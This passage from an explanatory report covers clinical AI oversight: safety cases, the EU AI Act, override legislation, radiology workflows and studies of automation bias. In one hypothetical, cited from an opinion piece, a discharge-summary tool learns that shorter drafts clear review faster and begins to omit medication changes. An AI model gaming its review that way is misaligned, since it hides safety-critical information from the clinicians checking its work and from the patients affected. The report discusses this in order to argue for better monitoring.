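These entries set the limits on the tool's use. In this example, staff may rely on it for ordering adult head scans from two named scanners, but never for deciding that a scan is normal. The telephone call and the alarm determine when its ordering must be overridden. Because the safety case assumes one missed bleed a week, the named lead has a reason to pause the tool if the department starts finding four. A hospital ought to add a condition for stopping the system, because TEWV's list of minimum contents for a safety case does not include one and a hospital could complete every step without it.

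### Updating the case after a change

TEWV reviews the safety case and hazard log after any change by the manufacturer or the trust, after a serious incident, and at least once a year. When someone reports a problem, the safety officer considers whether it reveals a new hazard, changes the risk of a known one or shows that a control works less well than the team believed. If an audit found that radiologists routinely silenced the 45-minute alarm, the remaining risk score for a missed bleed would no longer be justified, even if nobody had been harmed yet.

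Removing a tool also requires an assessment. Once the emergency department expects flagged scans within minutes, switching the tool off creates a risk that did not exist before the hospital bought it. The plan for working without the tool therefore belongs in the safety case from the beginning.

### How often hospitals do this

Most of the digital technology in the NHS appears to have no safety case on record. In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, including hospital trusts, ambulance trusts and the integrated care boards that plan local services. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported how many technologies they used, 14,747 in total. A product used by ten trusts counts ten times, because each trust has to do its own DCB0160 assessment.

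Of the deployments with usable data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had neither. At the median care-providing trust, about a quarter of deployments had both. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including one trust with 50 technologies, so compliance is possible on a moderate scale. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a national council of clinical safety officers, called the findings "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

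The researchers acknowledge several limits. The organisations reported on themselves and interpreted the standards differently. Some trusts counted as few as three technologies, while another counted 1,115. The researchers did not know how complex or widely used each technology was, so they could not estimate the risk to patients. They also did not judge the quality of existing safety cases, some of which may be lightly edited templates. The study did not cover general practice or social care.

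The figures also cover all digital technology, so they do not show the compliance rate for AI tools. Newly bought tools may do better than the average, since one organisation said that it began this work only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. A missing safety case does not prove that nobody considered the risks, but staff deciding when to stop a tool still cannot consult it.

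Oskrochi and colleagues use the case of QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, to counter some safety officers' argument that old systems with years of trouble-free use probably carry less risk. A coding error in one version went undetected or uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. This is a strong example for AI because a tool that wrongly ranks a small share of patients can also seem to work well for a long time.

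In August 2026 the researchers published a further analysis of the replies, with slightly different totals, and concluded that NHS organisations are "systematically failing to comply with legislated digital safety standards". According to a BMJ Group press release, they blame poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective assurance processes and treating the safety officer's job as an extra duty. Trusts reported an average of 1.3 full-time safety officers. Given the earlier average of 107 technologies per provider trust, that is about 80 technologies per officer, and the written comments suggested that the real capacity was lower. The researchers admit that interviews would have revealed more about causes than short written comments. Still, the staffing figures alone make it hard to see how most trusts could keep their safety cases up to date.

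### Software that changes

A separate criticism is that the standards would not suit AI even if every hospital followed them. Khozam (2025), an NHS pharmacist, argues in the opinion piece *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* that they assume software behaves consistently, that testing reveals all its risks and that it will work in use as it did in testing. In one of her examples, a tool that drafts discharge summaries learns that shorter drafts get through review faster and begins to omit changes to medication. She wants manufacturers' safety cases to include tests designed to provoke failures. She also wants hospitals to keep the tool's outputs, review them for gradual changes and be able to return to the manual system.

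The criticism is partly fair. DCB0160 covers maintenance and modification as well as first use, so the standards do allow for software that changes. Many image-reading tools also give the same answer for the same scan until the manufacturer updates them. The weakness is that TEWV relies on the manufacturer to announce a change, or on its own staff to report a change or an incident, to prompt a review. A supplier may upgrade the model behind a scribe without telling anyone. Drift, a change in a tool's performance over time as patients, equipment, software or working practice change, may involve no event that anyone would report. A yearly review could leave either problem undetected for many months.

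NHS England accepts that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. It held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and there was wide support for stricter requirements where the risk is higher. Participants also said that AI governance was missing, monitoring after launch was too weak and current ways of enforcing compliance were insufficient. NHS England then ran a public consultation, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, from 29 June to 11 September 2026.

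In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, thinks the standards need to be used better more than they need to be replaced. He considers them the right instrument, but says that in practice they have become paperwork to satisfy procurement. He asks for a role for patients, a link between digital incidents and national learning, and more time, authority and protection for safety officers. The compliance figures support his last request, because safety officers already cannot keep up with their work and new rules for AI would add to it. Khozam's point about unannounced changes also calls for new requirements on manufacturers.

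NHS England has promised to report on the responses and on how it proposes to revise the standards. It appears not to have done so by early December 2026, and the 2018 versions remain in force.

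## Overriding or ignoring a single AI result

A safety case sets out in advance what staff may use an AI tool for, but it doesn't settle disagreements over a single result, such as when the tool flags a bleed and the radiologist sees none. The hospital has to establish beforehand whose judgement counts and how the disagreement will be recorded for anyone who reviews the case later.

### Where the authority comes from

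The first source of a clinician's authority to override an AI result is their licence. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed human being may practise medicine in the state. Physicians may use AI but must still show the skill and care of a reasonably careful colleague in similar circumstances. Because doctors are responsible for their diagnoses, they must be free to reject the software's.

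The position in British radiology is much the same. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* is a 2026 consultation draft about the systems that hold a department's reading lists and images. It leaves radiologists with medicolegal responsibility for interpretation "whether or not AI has been used". The first edition, *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021), had the same rule without those words. The college appears not to have published a final second edition by early December 2026.

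A clinician can also be obliged to override a result when the tool is used outside its approved intended use. If the manufacturer of the invented head CT tool intends it only for adults, the radiologist should disregard its result on a child's scan, because neither a flag nor the absence of one is meaningful there. Hospital policy sets the other rules, such as which staff may reject which results. A policy can reasonably send some decisions to a more senior person, but it should never make a clinician report a finding they do not believe is there.

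### Human oversight in European law

The most detailed legal rules are in Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. They cover "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body, although the duties do not yet apply to those devices.

Article 14 is about design and falls mainly on the provider, usually the manufacturer. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer can build them into the product, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or do both. It must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

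- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
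- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure

The article also requires two people to confirm a result, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, so it does not require a second reader for a scan.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though it may organise its own resources for this as it chooses. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell affected workers and their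 representatives before using the system at work. The remaining paragraphs cover monitoring, suspension and serious incidents, data protection assessments, registration by public bodies, informing people about certain decisions, police use of biometric identification, and cooperation with regulators.

These articles require the means to override a result but do not protect the person who does so. They also refer to the people assigned to oversight, who may not include everyone who uses the tool. A hospital could name its lead radiologist as the overseer and leave the night radiologist with no way to dismiss a flag while the lead is off duty, which would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

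In France, by contrast, a provision of the Public Health Code introduced by the 2021 bioethics law requires professionals who use a device based on machine learning from large datasets to make sure that the patient knows about it and, where relevant, learns of the resulting interpretation. Professionals must have access to the patient data the device used and to its results, and its designers must make its workings explainable to users. The provision does not expressly require a clinician to approve every result, although French commentators often speak of a "human guarantee". It gives clinicians some of the information they need to disagree with a device, but their authority to do so comes from the ordinary rules of medical practice.

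### American attempts to protect the clinician

With a new law, AB 1979, California came close to protecting clinicians who override AI. The law requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgement when an AI system informs care. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The final definition covers systems that aid decisions about "timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment", so it seems to include a tool that only reorders a reading list. The hospital lobby opposed an earlier version, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists a neutral position on the amended bill.

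The union National Nurses United described a second bill, AB 2575, as affirming health workers' right to override unsafe outputs "without fear of retaliation". The April version would also have stopped developers from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker had failed to override the output, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). An amended version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* would have required employers to tell staff, on hiring and every year, that they could ask for a summary of how a system produced its outputs.

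Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026, the day he signed AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions of clinical standards outside that office's expertise. The objection has some merit, because finding that a hospital punished a nurse for a reasonable override requires judging whether the override was reasonable. But the commissioner could take advice from the nursing board, so the objection applies more to the choice of judge than to the protection. The veto message did not address the liability provision. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) reports that the governor signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had backed, and that both vetoed bills concerned health workers.

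The *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would go further than either. Employers would have to let professionals override an output in good time when they judge it appropriate for the patient, and train them to do so. Each employer would also need an AI committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. The bill would prohibit dismissal, demotion, worse shifts and other penalties for a proper override, and would let clinicians sue. Senator Edward Markey introduced it in October 2025, and the summary site congress.wiki shows no progress since.

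The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the output, whether or not the clinician considered the output first. But it protects the clinician only if they judged the override appropriate at the time, so a nurse who never saw the alert would have difficulty claiming that protection.

No state appears to have enacted comparable protection. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reviews state laws up to May 2026. These laws deal mainly with insurers, chatbots and mental health care, and none protects a clinician who overrides a tool. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's bill *HB4804* would have placed AI decision support under the control of a registered nurse.

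### At the workstation

Whether a radiologist sees the scan or the AI's result first depends on how the hospital connects its systems. In the Royal College of Radiologists' proposed workflow, the radiographer marks the examination as complete, which sends the images to the AI. When the analysis is finished, a message moves the scan onto the reading list. The AI's result is therefore already available when the radiologist opens the scan, ideally as a layer of marks that the radiologist can switch off.

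If a scan joins the list only after the AI has finished, a crashed AI server could keep it off the list. The draft calls the completion message essential for patient safety but does not specify what should happen if it never arrives. The invented hospital would need a time limit, perhaps five minutes, after which a scan joins the list without an AI result. It would also have to check that the 45-minute alarm in its hazard log counts from the end of the scan, not from when the scan joins the list.

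The draft reverses the order for trainees, who should form their own interpretation before they see the AI's marks. Seeing the marks first may anchor their judgement and stop them learning to find abnormalities themselves. The draft gives no reason to think consultants are immune to anchoring, and it warns any radiologist who amends a report after a late AI result to reassess the images independently. A department could hide the marks from everyone until the reader has noted a first impression, which would add a few seconds to every scan. That would help less with the head CT tool, because a scan's position at the top of the list already reveals the suspected finding.

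A hospital also has to decide whether a radiologist may dismiss a result silently, by switching off the marks and signing the report, which the draft does not address. Silent dismissal is acceptable when the mark is only an aid to the radiologist and nobody else will act on it. If emergency doctors can see the flag, the radiologist should have to respond to it, because otherwise those doctors can't tell whether the radiologist rejected it or never noticed it. Requiring a response to every result also causes a problem, because people who have to close a box 50 times a day soon close it without reading it.

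Whoever has the authority to make a decision should also have the authority to overrule an AI result that affects it. A consultant radiologist can reject any AI flag. A trainee can disagree with a flag in a provisional report, which the consultant then confirms or changes. Some British radiographers are trained to report certain scans and can reject flags on those scans. The Society of Radiographers' *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* (2026), a joint statement with the radiologists' college and the medical physicists' institute, calls for clinicians to retain oversight throughout, but it does not specify how that authority should be divided among them.

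Who may override a result should also depend on the direction of the disagreement. Anyone on the team should be able to treat a patient as more urgent than the software rates them, because a false alarm usually only interrupts a colleague. A radiographer who notices a bright patch on an unflagged scan can telephone the radiologist without being qualified to report the scan, and a ward nurse can call a doctor when no deterioration alert has appeared. Treating a patient as less urgent requires someone competent to rule the problem out, so the hospital should specify which deterioration alerts a nurse may close alone.

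### Three rules for disagreement

The simplest rule is that the clinician responsible for the decision has final authority to override or ignore the AI result. This rule is quick, keeps authority and responsibility together, and is the only practical one for a radiologist working alone at night. Its weakness is that an AI result can correct a clinician's mistake only if that same clinician changes their mind.

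A second reader can correct for this. In British breast screening, two people already read each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles differences. A hospital could similarly call for another opinion when a radiologist disagrees with the AI. The time this takes depends on how often they disagree. A radiologist who read every scan correctly would disagree with the invented tool 20 times a week, over its 19 false flags and one missed bleed. At five minutes each, second readings would take 100 minutes a week, much of it at hours when no second reader is in the building.

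The third option is to send the case to a group, such as a departmental meeting or a panel of specialists. The group can weigh a difficult scan against the patient's history and earlier images, which suits decisions that can wait, such as whether a lung nodule needs a biopsy. Group review is too slow for a bleed that may need treatment within the hour, but it can help staff learn from the case afterwards.

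There is little evidence on which rule catches the most errors. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, notes that most studies evaluate algorithms in isolation rather than their interaction with radiologists at work. For the head CT tool, a mixed rule seems best, in which the radiologist decides at once and asks for a second reading only when they reject a flag but remain unsure. If they find a bleed the tool missed, they should telephone the treating doctor immediately, because waiting for a second opinion would add to the delay the tool has already caused.

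### What the record shows

The Royal College of Radiologists wants an AI tool's marks stored with the images in standard formats, and a text label such as "haemorrhage" sent to both the image archive and the reporting system. For now, it accepts a copy of the image with the marks permanently drawn on, but it prefers formats that let the reader remove them. The hospital should keep the original output even when the radiologist rejects it, because the same scan may produce a different result after a software update, and without the stored output nobody could reconstruct what the radiologist saw.

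The draft also calls for AI suppliers to send a declaration with each result, listing the abnormalities the software looked for and its sensitivity and specificity for each. The declaration is most useful when a scan has no flag. An unmarked head scan may mean that the software looked for bleeding and found none, that it looked only for fractures, or that it never ran, and nobody can tell which from the images alone.

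The draft has no rule for recording a disagreement with the AI or for whether the radiology report should mention the AI. A sensible rule would depend on who can see the AI's output. If only the radiologist can see the flag, the report can describe the scan and leave the AI out. If the emergency department can see it too, a report of "no bleeding" beside a label reading "haemorrhage" can lead to a second argument, like the midnight call to another hospital that a British radiologist described to Ganesh and colleagues. A sentence such as "The AI flag corresponds to calcification; no haemorrhage" would usually prevent this.

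Hospitals could instead hide the output from everyone outside radiology. That avoids confusion once the radiologist has reported the scan, but before then the emergency doctor may be the only person available to act on a correct flag. The draft's preferred compromise for a suspected bleed is to move the scan up the reading list, so that a radiologist reads it urgently before any diagnosis is made. The radiologist may then decide to issue a critical alert.

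### A short override record

The invented hospital could use the following record. Software completes most of it, and the radiologist adds a reason.

| Field | Completed by | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and time | Reporting system | Adult head CT, 02:14, scanner 2 |
| Tool and version | Reporting system | Head CT tool, version 3.2 |
| AI result | Reporting system | Suspected bleeding |
| Reader | Reporting system | Radiologist on call |
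| Reader's finding | Reporting system, from the signed report | No bleeding |
| Reason for disagreeing | Radiologist, from a short list | Calcification |
| Delay or harm to any patient | Radiologist, only if known | None known |
| Second opinion wanted | Radiologist, one tick | No |

If choosing a reason takes ten seconds, recording 20 disagreements a week takes the whole department under four minutes. With a two-minute free-text form, it would take 40 minutes a week, or about 35 hours a year. Radiologists have reason to resist the longer form. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) cites the college's 2024 census, in which 37% of radiology departments reported that AI had increased their workload and 56% reported no effect.

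The short form helps the named lead spot patterns that individual radiologists may not notice. For example, if 12 of the 19 false flags in a week come from scanner 2 and have the same recorded reason, the lead knows where to look. The record is weaker evidence about any single case, because a tired radiologist may choose the first reason on the list, or the tool may have been right. It also omits bleeds that both the radiologist and the tool missed, because there was no disagreement to record. The lead therefore needs to compare a sample of cases with later scans or the patient's eventual diagnosis.

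The department should spend more time on the 50 or so missed bleeds a year than on the false flags, and for each missed bleed it should also record how long the scan waited and whether the delay affected treatment. If even the short form is too much work, a department could record every missed bleed but only one in five false flags and still see most patterns.

Clinicians may fear that managers will use override records to rank them. The U.S. Senate bill would prohibit employers from sharing override data that identify an individual, except to inform a patient about a decision or in legal proceedings. It would still let a hospital review the tool's performance. The ban would encourage honest entries, but a strict reading might also prevent a department from discussing a radiologist who repeatedly rejects correct flags. A better arrangement would give the lead access to individual cases for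 safety review and limit managers' performance reports to totals for the tool. Lawyers may also seek the records after a patient is harmed, which is another reason to keep entries factual.

### Compulsory tools, hidden inputs and unread results

A hospital can require staff to use a tool without requiring them to agree with it. It may reasonably require radiologists to open flagged scans first, since colleagues rely on that order, or nurses to answer a deterioration alert within 15 minutes. It goes too far if it sets a target for how often staff agree with the tool or makes them get a manager's permission for each override. Nonalgorithmic points out that, even without such rules, giving clinicians the final judgement does not settle what happens when they have to resist a system the institution bought and encouraged everyone to use. A written promise not to discipline staff for a reasoned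 override would be a start, and a hospital can make one without waiting for legislation.

An AI result is harder to check when its inputs are hidden. A radiologist can compare a flag with the scan, but a nurse who receives a risk score calculated from dozens of measurements may not know which of them raised it, or whether one came from another patient's blood sample. The nurse can still examine the patient. The safest rule is that a high score sends somebody to the bedside, but a low score never cancels a check or excuses staff from seeing a patient who looks ill. The hospital should require independent evidence before a score leads to a treatment with serious risks.

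Sometimes no clinician reads the result before it takes effect. The Royal College of Radiologists said in January 2026 that autonomous AI in British radiology and oncology was "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", although large trials were under way. California's AB 1979 prohibits health facilities from letting AI independently perform a function that requires a professional licence. By contrast, Utah has a supervised pilot in which, according to Silverboard and colleagues, AI independently renews certain routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions.

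A clinician may still be able to reverse an AI result that took effect unread. For example, a pharmacist may catch a wrong prescription renewal before the patient collects the tablets. But if software wrongly reported a head scan as normal and sent the patient home, a radiologist checking the next morning could call the patient back but could not undo the delay. Before allowing any result to take effect unread, a hospital should therefore work out how quickly an error would do harm, who would notice it, and whether that person could reverse it in time. If an error would do harm before anyone checked the result, a clinician has to read it first.

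## How clinicians respond when the AI is wrong

The authority to override an AI result protects patients only if the clinician notices that the result is wrong. In recent experiments, many clinicians missed errors even when they had been trained in the weaknesses of AI and could choose not to read its advice. Clinicians also reject correct results, a particular risk with tools that raise many false alarms.

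### Trials with planted errors

The most direct test is to give doctors advice that the researchers know to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, which was randomised and run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, a language model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors were offered error-free advice, and the other half were offered advice with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

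Part of that gap may be help that the second group missed, because the first had good advice on every case and no group worked without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested clinicians both with and without AI in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients whose breathing had failed because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. Each clinician chose treatments for three cases alone and then six with AI. On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% when they saw the AI's estimate. With the estimate, they chose more unnecessary treatments and withheld more necessary ones. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians,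 though the study was too small to test that difference.

Wrong AI advice can also change how doctors manage a patient even when they read the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which some trainee radiologists put a breast image in the correct category despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to fit the AI. The equivalent in the invented department would be a radiologist who reports no bleeding but recommends a repeat scan because of the AI's flag. The department's override record would count that as a successful override.

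Other studies found doctors harder to mislead. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people with an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the tool gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while lay people's fell by about 21%. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

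*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a mistake after seeing the AI's advice. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the 7% understates how often the experts abandoned a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

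These results vary partly because the studies used different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of real experts doing realistic work found a much weaker effect or none. The choice of participants can't explain the Pakistani and American results, since both trials used qualified clinicians on medical cases. But these were written cases, and Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure of treating real patients might change how far clinicians rely on AI. A hospital would be unwise to use a single percentage from any of these studies in its own safety case.

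### Skill after months of routine use

Short experiments cannot show what happens to clinicians who use AI every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI marks possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with examinations also done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points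 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have lost some skill or vigilance, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. A loss of skill that the AI only partly offset could explain this, but busier clinics could explain it equally well. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

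In their published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguished automation bias, a failure of judgement at the bedside, from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably. They considered reallocation harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it would need if the tool failed or misled its users. They recommended regular work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that they had meant only to generate a hypothesis.

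Later studies have mostly been reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. After adjustment for differences between the doctors but not between their patients, the result is compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding one, smaller than the 31% fall estimated in Poland. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but showed no clear lasting gain or loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial is weak evidence about trainees.

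A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their performance without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The study covered a single centre, and the research team included developers of the tool. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI, which might mean that the tool distracts them with trivial growths. However, Okumura and colleagues matched the two groups but did not assign patients at random, so the group without AI may have included more patients with cancer.

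The colonoscopy studies are reason enough to check whether routine AI use erodes skill, though they don't establish that it does. Checking is especially important in a department that would have to manage without its tool during a suspension.

### Missed cancers on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists. Each mammogram came with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

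Experience helped, but not nearly enough. The drop probably exaggerates what would happen in a clinic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is a machine's advice. Suggestions wrong 30% of the time would also be unusual in a hospital-approved product, and nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion.

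In a pilot study published in July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers interpret 60 mammography cases alone, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on cancers the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. But on normal mammograms the tool had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, perhaps because the tool displayed low suspicion scores next to some of its marks.

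Eye tracking showed that readers paused slightly less often and more briefly on the images with unmarked cancers. The rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 pauses a second, so readers may have looked at some of these cancers and judged them harmless. The study had only ten readers and an unusually high share of AI errors, so it can't establish how large the effect would be in daily screening.

For the invented head CT tool, this suggests that unflagged scans are more dangerous than flagged ones. A flag shows the radiologist where the problem might be, so they can check it. Without a flag, a radiologist reading late in a shift has a reason to expect nothing abnormal, even though the hospital's safety case does not allow the reading list to label the scan "clear".

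### False alarms and good advice ignored

Tools that predict deterioration tend to cause the opposite problem. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, sells a widely used model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 test of the model by Wong and colleagues on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis.

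The sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested produced about seven false alerts for every true one. Frequent false alarms can lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff respond less to all alarms, and this reduces a tool's value. For example, if a model detects 80% of sepsis cases but nurses have stopped answering half of its alerts, the hospital benefits in only 40% of cases. Wong and colleagues did not study how nurses responded, so their figures explain why fatigue is likely but don't measure how much occurred.

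Researchers later found that the model's performance varied between hospitals and was worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A more recent meta-analysis also found wide variation and recommended that hospitals choose their alert thresholds carefully. According to TechTarget, Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients, and that a 2026 study had validated the current model in four health systems. The 12% figure therefore applies to one version of the model in one place, so hospitals need to measure their own.

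Doctors can also fail to use good advice even when false alarms have not worn them down. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases, with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

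However, suspicion of AI can help clinicians catch its errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how second readers respond to a first opinion from either AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the opinion came from AI. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because, at the chosen threshold, it flagged too many normal cases as suspicious.

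### When an override improves the result

Whether clinicians should override more or less often depends partly on how accurate they and the tool are. Suppose that a clinician answers a yes/no question correctly with probability *h* and the tool with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. The clinician is right and the tool wrong with probability *h*(1 − *a*), and the reverse happens with probability *a*(1 − *h*). They disagree only in these two situations, because on a yes/no question two wrong answers are the same answer. The clinician is therefore right in this share of disagreements:

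*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

For a clinician who is right 90% of the time and a tool that is right 95% of the time, 1,000 cases would divide as follows:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 855 | 45 |
| Clinician wrong | 95 | 5 |

The clinician and the tool disagree in 140 cases, and the clinician is right in 45 of them (32%). A clinician who overrode the tool at every disagreement would reduce the number of correct answers from 950 to 900. Overriding helps only if the clinician can pick out the disagreements in which the tool is wrong. A clinician who overrode the tool in 40 cases, and was right in 30, would raise the number of correct answers to 970.

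The assumption that clinicians and AI err independently is doubtful, since a faint bleed or a blurred image is hard for both to read. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI in a trial. Without AI, the doctors were wrong in about 17% of 5,264 observations, but they were wrong in at least 81 (68%) of the 120 observations in which the AI was wrong. Some doctors made their unaided diagnosis after the aided one and may have remembered the AI's answer, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

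When the tool is more accurate than the clinician, overriding it is less likely to be right if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If the clinician in the table shared 30 of the tool's 50 errors instead of five, the two would disagree in only 90 cases, and the clinician would be right in 20 of them, or 22%. Even if they never made the same mistake, the clinician would be right in only 33% of disagreements. Shared errors also cause no disagreement, so nothing prompts a second look.

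The formula wrongly treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the radiologist in the invented department detects 95% of bleeds and correctly clears 99% of other scans, while the tool is right 90% of the time on each. When the tool flags a scan and the radiologist sees no bleeding, the radiologist is right about 98% of the time. When the radiologist sees bleeding on an unflagged scan, the radiologist is right only 36% of the time, because bleeds are rare and the tool flags most of them. The radiologist should still raise the alarm. Doing so causes less harm on average if missing a bleed is at least twice as bad as a false alarm, and it is surely far worse than that.

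The formula also relies on averages, but a clinician sometimes has information that the tool lacks. For example, a radiologist may learn that the patient was injected with contrast dye an hour earlier, which is a good explanation for a bright patch on the scan. The radiologist's average accuracy then matters less than the quality of the reason. This is another argument for asking clinicians to record why they disagree, since "contrast dye" is much better grounds for an override than general distrust of the software.

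### What helps clinicians catch errors

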